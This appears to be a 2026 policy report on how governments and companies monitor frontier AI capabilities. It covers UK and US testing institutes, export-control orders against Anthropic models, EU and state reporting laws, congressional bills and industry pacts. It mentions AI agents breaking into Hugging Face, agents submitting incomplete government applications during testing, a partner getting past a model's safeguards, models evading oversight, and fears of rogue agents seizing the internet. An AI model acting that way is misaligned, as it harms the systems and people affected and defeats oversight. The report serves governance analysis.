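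AISI then tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Claude Mythos Preview. Developers often continue training a model after giving an assessor a checkpoint. The newer checkpoint completed the network simulation in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, an attack on industrial control equipment, in three of ten attempts, which the earlier checkpoint had never done. Testing only the earlier checkpoint would have understated what a model of the same name could do within weeks.

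Ten attempts per checkpoint is a small sample. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still lead by this much on the 32-step network nearly one time in five by chance. The success on the second simulation makes a real improvement more likely, but measuring its size would take many more runs. Longer simulations are expensive, so a monitor on a fixed budget has to choose between testing more checkpoints and testing each one more thoroughly.

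### What Washington did in 2026

The British institute's findings are mostly advice to ministers and the public. US officials went further and restricted models, although it is unclear how much CAISI's testing contributed to the restrictions.

The presidential order of 2 June gave the main role to agencies other than CAISI. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) makes the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency responsible for a classified process to test the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The order has these agencies consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, but doesn't name CAISI. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so being far better at automating AI research would not make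 a model qualify.

Earlier drafts of the executive order asked developers for 90 days of early access instead of 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Thirty days may be enough to judge one model's hacking skills, but the developer could still use the model in-house for as long as it liked before giving early access. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance, and a developer that skipped the process would not violate it.

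The government took more forceful action ten days later, on Friday 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

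The finding behind this order apparently came from a company, not a government institute. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. Sacks said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, that the government already knew about them, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them too.

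An established testing programme should have been able to settle much of this. CAISI had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and officials could have run the same requests through Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 and compared the answers. If they did, they published nothing about it. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who observed that the order had no formal testing process behind it and no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous.

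The order's legal basis was also doubtful because the Commerce Department applied an export control to people's use of a chatbot. Export law lets the department privately inform a company, in an "is-informed" letter, that a particular transaction now needs a licence. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor exports to China, as Just Security explains.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The department cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but it barred every foreign national without explaining which military uses it had in mind. It also cited a law that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Neither the regulation nor the law establishes that using a model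 is an export.

The difficulty is whether using Fable 5 counts as a "release" of controlled technology. Under the export rules, releasing such technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. The department has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could reply that a rival might send a model enormous numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, a technique called distillation. But the rules exclude compiled software from this kind of export even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code, and the Harvard Law Review essay argues that there is little reason to treat distillation differently.

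Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter became public, thought the government had at least a plausible legal framework. He thought the law best fit control of the model weights, but Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so such a control would have affected mainly the company's foreign staff. He also points out that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if existing law clearly covered it. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Based on the letter's contents, the challengers seem to have the better argument, at least about ordinary use of the models inside the United States.

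By the end of June Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 to some users. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company's work with the government had led to "significant progress". He didn't announce a test that the model had passed, so other developers couldn't learn what they would have to do to avoid the same treatment.

The delay of GPT-5.6 had even less legal support, because officials only asked for it. OpenAI had kept the White House informed of the model's capabilities, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), and then agreed to a limited rollout. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told employees that this was not the company's "preferred long term model". OpenAI sent the government a list of proposed customers and received feedback on it. Its executives told WIRED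 that they couldn't share how the White House made its decisions (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*).

In July this arrangement seemed to become the general rule. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI would need the government to approve which partners received their most capable cyber models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said the companies participate voluntarily. That may be legally correct, but OpenAI received the government's request less than two weeks after the government forced OpenAI's main competitor to withdraw two models, and OpenAI can't have felt entirely free to refuse.

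The administration completed its voluntary testing framework in August and showed it to a handful of companies, but then declined to publish it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) notes that companies outside the briefing might not volunteer for a process they know little about. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' warning that the government might be quietly choosing who gets a head start. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

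TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that it also covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. If only one kind of model could be reviewed before release, it should be open models, because a developer can withdraw a closed model if a test reveals a danger, but anybody can keep a copy of an open model once its weights are published.

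### Should the state own the tests?

The two institutes give Whittlestone and Clark's case for government ownership a better test than it could have had in 2021.

Security clearance gives government institutes an advantage over nonprofits. An official who knows how a weapon works can judge whether a model's instructions for building one would work, and a nonprofit usually can't obtain that knowledge. A government can also keep its test questions away from developers who might train on them.

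A government can keep test questions secret and still publish the results. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST introduced a programme that grades models on data withheld from developers. Similarly, the chemistry benchmark from Scale AI and CAISI has 600 questions that models should not have seen before, about work that could be used for good or harm. Scale has tested about 30 frontier models on it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports accuracy of about 50% in general and 67% for the best models. Scale also found that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. Running a test like this every six months would produce a public trend in scores without revealing the questions.

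A public agency doesn't sell models and answers to elected officials, so people have some reason to trust it more than a company that tests its own models. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. CAISI does only the technical part of that job. It can't require companies to hand over models, and nobody outside government can examine most of its results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people shouldn't accept what AI systems produce on institutional faith alone. Nor should they accept a government's unpublished assessments of those systems on that basis.

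Government testers are also less independent of sales than they seem, because governments are large customers. In May 2026 the US military announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). An official who finds a serious flaw in one of these systems might delay something the military wants to use. The government can also be hostile to a developer. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" before the June order, and Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Anthropic could reasonably suspect that officials acted out of spite, although this evidence does not prove it. Publishing test results for all the comparable models would have been the best way to answer that suspicion.

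Staffing has also been a problem. CAISI hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. Tracking a trend depends on people who remember how they ran the last test and why they changed it, and it's hard to keep such people in an agency with that turnover. OpenAI, one of the companies under examination, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that it doesn't see a capable examiner as a threat.

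Political direction of the centre may be getting stronger. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could soften or bury findings that the industry dislikes, while others think the connection could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and reporting to the White House would at least make it more likely that someone with power reads the results. The public would still need to know what the staff had found before the White House saw it, which is another reason to publish on a fixed schedule.

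A government may also want the findings for itself. When a test shows that a model can break into foreign networks, the NSA learns that it has acquired a useful tool. The June order gives the agency a role in selecting covered models and in a new clearinghouse that finds software flaws and decides which to fix first. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* objects that the order does not require the clearinghouse to disclose the flaws it finds, so the NSA and its partners could decide whether and when anyone fixes them. This is a criticism of what the order permits, not evidence of what the agencies have done. Foreign governments will still notice that the American body best informed about frontier models is partly an intelligence agency, and may give its assurances little weight.

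Enforcement also makes it harder to monitor models when developers can refuse access. OpenAI told officials about GPT-5.6 early, and the model's release was then restricted. Another developer might decide to share its next model as late as possible, or to volunteer a weaker checkpoint. The government could make access compulsory. Alternatively, it could separate the staff who measure models from the officials who restrict them, and publish the threshold at which the staff refer a case to those officials. In 2026 it did neither, so developers who were open with the government risked having their models restricted.

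Britain has so far avoided many of these problems. It has a larger budget, publishes regularly and has no record of suspending models because of its findings. Its institute still depends on foreign companies choosing to cooperate, and Britain has few frontier developers of its own that it could compel. State ownership alone seems to explain little about the quality of the monitoring, since both institutes are state-owned but only one has maintained a public record of capability growth.

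### The Super Intelligence Force

The US government reorganised again in the autumn of 2026. Trump ordered his administration to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

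The Force is a coordinating committee. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do, so its report would be due around the start of February 2027. Its charter also requires it to review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other AI incidents, and to look for ways to strengthen the response using existing legal powers. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the groups the Force will consult, including consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical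 infrastructure and AI companies.

Clayton has since made incident reporting one of his top priorities. On 17 October he gave the example of Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. He said the government had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the Force is considering making such reporting mandatory. Clayton also wants the government to put into practice the promises companies made in the September White House Accord.

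In a memorandum dated 13 October and made public on 5 November, the Justice Department set up a companion task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and to serve as the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force will also write guidance on how prosecutors should judge a company's compliance measures. One of its leaders wants to strengthen routine reporting on the technology's risks, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, but the task force deals with misuse and fraud and has no role in testing models.

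Neither body has the job of measuring how fast AI is improving. The Force could still recommend such measurement in February, and it could use CAISSI's existing tests if the centre keeps enough staff to run them. The plans Clayton has described so far focus on incidents, which companies report after something has gone wrong. A developer would have nothing to report if its models were improving twice as fast as anyone expected but had not broken into anything.

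## Reporting required by law

Clayton's incident reports would join reporting duties that already exist in Europe and several American states. A law can require developers to provide figures that a testing institute can only request, with penalties for withholding them. The existing laws mainly require companies to report how they manage catastrophic risks and what has gone wrong. They require much less information about how fast capabilities are growing. The first American rule, which lasted less than fifteen months, in some ways required more.

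### The 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Any company training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report to the federal government. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was 10^23.

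Companies had to describe their current and planned training, their protections against theft of the model weights, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The order defined a large cluster as one with a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, such a cluster would take about a month to train a model that reached the threshold.

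In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, with each one covering a company's plans for the next six months. Apart from the safety tests, the reports did not measure capability. But a few years of them would have shown officials how quickly training runs and clusters were growing, partly in advance. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the department had finalised the quarterly rule. American lawmakers later copied the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. California, which passed the first of the state laws that followed, did not copy the order's requirement for advance notice of training runs.

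### The EU AI Act

European law still requires some advance notice. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. Companies budget computing power well before a large run, so the Commission can receive notice before the model is finished.

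These developers must also test their models, including by deliberately attacking them, and reduce the risks they find. They must secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. They must keep technical documentation covering the computing power used in training and the results of evaluations, and give it to the Commission on request. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

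The Commission could compare the documents for successive models to see how training compute and test scores had changed. However, the documents are not designed for that purpose, and a developer may use different tests for each model.

A code of practice that accompanies the Act comes closer to covering the pace of AI progress. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, while Meta refused. Signatories divide dangerous capabilities into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. These forecasts are valuable, especially if officials later compare them with what happened. But they cover only dangerous capabilities, and they go to the Commission's AI Office, which doesn't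 have to publish them.

The Act is weak on models that a company keeps to itself. Its preamble exempts models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others. The Commission could argue that an agent building a company's next product is essential to it, but a developer could dispute this, and settling the matter might take longer than building the next model.

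### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) explains. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

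When a developer releases a new frontier model, it publishes a report on the model's uses, restrictions and risk assessments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that rules triggered by public release don't address the risks of automated research.

SB 53 partly fills this gap. Every three months, a large developer sends the emergency office a summary of any assessments it has made of catastrophic risks from using its models in-house. The developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it notifies the office in writing. This is the most frequent regular report required by any state law described here, and it covers the right models. But the summary is about risk, so a company could describe the chance that an internal model escapes its control without mentioning that the model does twice as much research as its predecessor.

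New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires safety disclosures and incident reports. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, who will have 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits, from 2028, of whether developers comply with its safeguards, the first such requirement in any state.

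A compliance audit can establish whether a company kept its promises, which outsiders cannot confirm from a published framework. The auditor will learn about the pace of capability growth only if the company promised to track it. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a category for AI self-improvement, so an auditor could check whether OpenAI had assessed its models in that category. The auditor might then learn that a model had crossed a threshold, but not necessarily how quickly its capabilities had grown.

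Anthropic and OpenAI took part in the negotiations over the Illinois law and helped shape New York's. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called the approach "reverse federalism", because matching state laws could set a national standard before Congress acted. The evidence doesn't establish that the companies kept awkward questions about pace out of the laws, and OpenAI has since asked for a law that would make every laboratory report publicly on automation. Legislators may have been thinking about accidents and weapons, which voters and prosecutors understand better than doubling times.

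CSET notes that the transparency laws enacted so far do not focus on indicators of progress in automating AI research. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules, including the European code and the California and New York laws, either cover internal research inadequately or do not specify which indicators to report.

### The bills before Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the most detailed federal proposal, the *FRONTIER Act*, in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and sort developers into tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report with each new release and notify the Under Secretary of critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

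Large developers would also have to publish a risk framework, hire an independent auditor each year to check that they followed it, and send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from internal use at least every three months. As in California, a company could propose a different schedule, but here the government would have to agree to it.

Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier could examine unredacted records, interview staff and inspect systems. At least every six months, it would assess whether the company's safeguards were adequate, including those for models used in-house. The government and the company would receive the assessment at the same time, so the company would have less opportunity to soften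 it.

The bill doesn't require the verifier to report on the pace of research, though a verifier with that much access could learn a great deal about it. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or a model that evades control. Rapid progress isn't such an incident, though it could make one more likely. If AI's share of a company's research rose from 1% to 26%, the company might mention the rise in the quarterly summary when discussing loss of control, but it would have no clear duty to give the figure. The Under Secretary could perhaps require the figure through the rules on report formats, but a developer could object that this went beyond the law.

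The bill's coverage rules would weaken it as a monitoring tool. A developer counts as large only if it has more than $50 million in revenue over three years and at least $1 billion in AI spending. A well-funded laboratory that sold nothing and used its models only for research would therefore escape the quarterly report, although outsiders know least about companies of this kind.

The bill would let the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it. It would also require the official to consider improvements in efficiency, but these are a reason to lower the threshold, or at least to have the option.

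The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) is narrower, but it mentions research automation directly. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 25 June. Developers of models that the Commerce Department designates as risky would have seven days to report certain events to the department. These include attempts by a model to evade oversight, theft of model weights, and near misses that avoided harm only by luck. They also include evidence that a model has shown "when unprompted" that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research, if the developer believes this could seriously affect national security or public safety.

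The phrase "when unprompted" could exclude most of what matters. According to *Comprehension Audits*, Anthropic's September figures are based on counting Claude as leading a task when it does most of the work "from a high-level ask". A lawyer could argue that such a request is a prompt. An agent that automated half of a company's research on its staff's instructions might then never trigger a report, while one that improved a training script on its own initiative might. Congress could fix this by deleting "when unprompted". Even then, the bill would produce only a single alert when a company noticed something alarming, which wouldn't show whether progress is speeding up.

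Moran's bill has more careful rules for handling the information. The Commerce Department would tell ten congressional leaders about each report, within 48 hours if serious harm was imminent or under way and otherwise within 30 days. The public could not obtain the reports through freedom-of-information requests, and governments could not use them to regulate the developer that submitted them or as evidence against it. These protections should make companies more candid, which matters after the delay of GPT-5.6. However, officials could still use a report to respond to a national security risk, and this exception is wide because officials who wanted to restrict a model would probably cite such a risk.

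Neither bill has become law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte wanted a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. Moran's bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in June with him as its only sponsor, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Both bills will lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 unless they pass first.

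The main dispute over the FRONTIER Act is how far it should limit state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office confirms that the original version targeted laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. That version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting. A state that later wanted figures on capability growth would have had to argue that requiring them fell outside these categories.

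On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revision that would preserve state laws that are more protective, expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. She had not released the full text by 29 November (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, with margins of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That should favour Trahan's version over Obernolte's, although neither version so far requires companies to report how fast their models are improving.

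### How often is often enough?

Suppose a law did require a capability measure, such as the time horizon. Recent estimates suggest that the time horizon doubles every four months, so it would grow by a factor of 2^(t/4) over t months. The table applies this formula to the reporting schedules in the laws and bills above, starting from a horizon of 16 hours.

| Interval | Growth between reports | 16 hours becomes | Existing or proposed duty on this schedule |
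|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 27 hours | Internal-use risk summaries (SB 53, FRONTIER Act) |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 45 hours | Updated model reports (EU code); verifiers' assessments (FRONTIER Act) |
| 1 year | 8-fold | 128 hours | Compliance audits (SB 315, FRONTIER Act) |
| 2 years | 64-fold | 1,024 hours | Review of coverage thresholds (FRONTIER Act) |

A horizon of 16 hours is two working days, and one of 1,024 hours is about half a working year. An official with a two-year-old figure would therefore have in mind a very different technology from the one in the laboratory. Delays in preparing reports make this worse. If an annual report takes three months to prepare, its figure will be 15 months old just before the next report appears, and the horizon will have grown more than 13-fold since it was measured.

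The interval between reports matters even more if the pace changes. If the doubling time fell from four months to two just after a report, the measure would grow 2.8-fold over the next three months instead of the expected 1.7-fold. METR's error ranges have been so wide that a single measurement could easily miss that difference. After six months, the growth would be eightfold instead of 2.8-fold, which is much harder to dismiss. Quarterly reports would probably reveal the change within six to nine months. An annual report would reveal it after a year, when the measure would be 64 times its starting value instead of eight.

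Quarterly reporting seems the slowest useful schedule for this purpose, and California has shown that a legislature can ask for it. Capabilities also jump when a new model is ready, so a law could require an additional report whenever a developer began using a substantially better model in-house. The rate of growth also matters when setting how long a law lasts. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, who opposes a proposed three-year ban on some state AI laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". At this rate, a capability measure would grow 512-fold during the ban.

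### Should growth figures be compulsory?

In a September 2026 paper, Chan and 21 co-authors ask policymakers to consider compulsory reports on research automation. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

The reports are meant to serve three purposes. The first is to help governments detect an acceleration that has already begun, using the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce and how quickly training is becoming more efficient. The second is to judge oversight, using companies' accounts of how they decide to expand the internal use of research agents and how they supervise those agents. The third, and most difficult, is to estimate whether automation could become self-reinforcing at all.

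That depends partly on the returns to research effort, r. Once AI does all the research, each improvement in AI adds to the research workforce, but further improvements also become harder to find. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the growing workforce outweighs the added difficulty, and slows if r is below 1. The paper cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill, based on historical data from three subfields, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else limited progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

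Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and a shortage of it might well be another obstacle to rapid AI progress. The limited data available suggest that AI software cannot improve explosively on its own if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unknown whether they must. Developers have spending and experiment records that could reduce both uncertainties, but they have few reasons to publish them. If the records showed that computing power was a firm bottleneck, governments would have less reason to seek emergency powers.

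Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, want much of the same information but would not compel companies to disclose it. In their August 2026 recommendations, they ask developers to publish data on the science of AI progress, on how well AI performs particular research tasks and on how far each company has automated its work. They would limit legal duties to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave.

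Fist and Khan think companies exaggerate the danger of publication. Developers in the United States and China probably already understand most industry-wide technical measures, so publishing them would not change who is ahead. Company figures on automation are more sensitive, but they consider the public interest in them "extraordinary". They say openness used to be normal. In 2020 OpenAI published detailed information about how it built GPT-3, and in 2022 Google published detailed scaling laws. They think employees who press their managers, and industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, could help restore this openness.

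One of their tests for any policy is that it should not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, which is a reasonable worry about broad powers to demand technical data. A legal definition may also miss what it is meant to capture. *Comprehension Audits* cites Field, Douglas and Krueger's survey of 25 AI researchers, in which 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Yet researchers doubted that anyone could define a good red line for it. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the real risk. This objection applies more strongly to a threshold that triggers restrictions than to a reporting duty, because a regulator can add or replace a reported indicator without deciding in advance which value is dangerous.

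Anthropic and OpenAI both released automation figures in September 2026, though no law required it. But the two companies measured different things, so nobody can tell from the figures which is further along. Benchmark results also conflict on whether progress has sped up. The Institute for Progress notes, in the full report behind the recommendations, that Anthropic's own benchmarking showed a faster trend beginning with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August.

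Either company can also stop publishing, and would be most tempted to if its research had suddenly accelerated and it wanted to keep the lead. Governments would most need the figures then, so Chan and colleagues have the better argument here. The law could require companies to send the government only a few standard indicators, in confidence, every quarter, and let them decide whether to publish more widely. This would give officials no new power to restrict a model. Developers might still hesitate to be candid, since the Commerce Department was able to issue its June order against Anthropic under existing powers.

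## Agreements among AI companies

Developers could produce comparable growth figures without a law requiring them to. Since 2024 they have made several agreements with one another or with governments, and in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside assessors work inside the company. But none of the arrangements in the table requires the companies to measure capability growth in the same way or send the results to the same place.

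| Arrangement | Parties | What they share or promise | Who checks | Penalty for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 developers, later 20 | Published safety frameworks | Each company reports on itself | None |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Private warnings about threats, flaws and worrying capabilities | No known outside body | None announced |
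| Mutual tests, summer 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Results of safety tests on each other's released models | Each other | None (a single exercise) |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Individual employees | A request to the US government | Nobody | None |
| Embedded evaluators, from October 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | Internal access for outside assessors | Assessors the company chooses | A broken public pledge |
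| White House Accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Safety controls and audits | An auditor each company hires, and a board committee | None in law |

### Summit promises and private exchanges

Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments at an AI summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company had to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below this limit.

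METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published such frameworks by 2025, including Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada. The commitments only partly explain these frameworks, because METR had introduced the idea in 2023 and the first company tried it that September. OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress before the Paris summit and cited a framework from December 2023, five months before it made the commitments. OpenAI assessed its own progress because the commitments set up no outside body to do so.

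The frameworks provide a little information about capability growth, for example when a company announces that a model has crossed one of its thresholds. But each company chooses its own thresholds and tests, and a model can improve a great deal between thresholds without an announcement.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, comes closer to a standing exchange of information between rivals. Its six members agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capabilities of concern. The last category could include early news that a model had become much better at breaking into networks. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details about how the sharing works. Outsiders can't tell how often members share information, and a member that wanted to protect its lead could withhold it.

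The Frontier Model Forum would be an obvious place for AI companies to agree on a common measure of capability, but its members have not agreed even on how to use outside assessors. In a report on outside assessments, the Forum acknowledges that its members often differ in their aims and approaches, and that few organisations can carry out these assessments rigorously and securely.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings that August. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Among other things, Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery and willingness to help with misuse, and found some of both.

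This exercise was useful because each company had the skill to test the other's models properly and little reason to overlook their faults, and no third party was needed. But it happened only once, covered models that were already public, and mostly tested their behavior rather than their capabilities. To track growth, the companies would have to repeat the same capability tests on internal models every few months. Each would then learn how far ahead or behind it was before the other's launch, and a company in the lead would have little reason to continue.

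### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of frontier developers published a joint statement. The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argue that the leading companies believe they are close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to control them, and that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

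The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind. akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the list, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Willison later recorded 1,324 signatories in total.

The statement came from employees, but it wasn't entirely independent of their employers. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Meta's position was much less clear, and the signature of its chief scientist, Zhao, evidently didn't commit the company. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that on the day Zhao signed, Mark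 Zuckerberg complained that rival laboratories' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

Several people signed with reservations. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become sprawling or excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. All three could probably accept shared monitoring more easily than shared limits, because monitoring needs fewer mechanisms than pacing and the laboratories could begin it themselves.

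The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky responded more bluntly to the executives who signed: "It is their company. They could just stop." This is a weak reply to the letter, because the letter's complaint is that a company that stops alone will lose to one that doesn't. It works better as a criticism of how little the companies have measured together, because publishing a growth figure would hurt a company far less than halting a training run. Anthropic and OpenAI both released figures on automation that September without apparent damage.

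### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei went further on 12 September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He thought that swarms of rogue AI agents might seize control of the internet within six months, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside developers, coordinating the pace of progress among companies, and then cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said they agreed the same day, and Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access".

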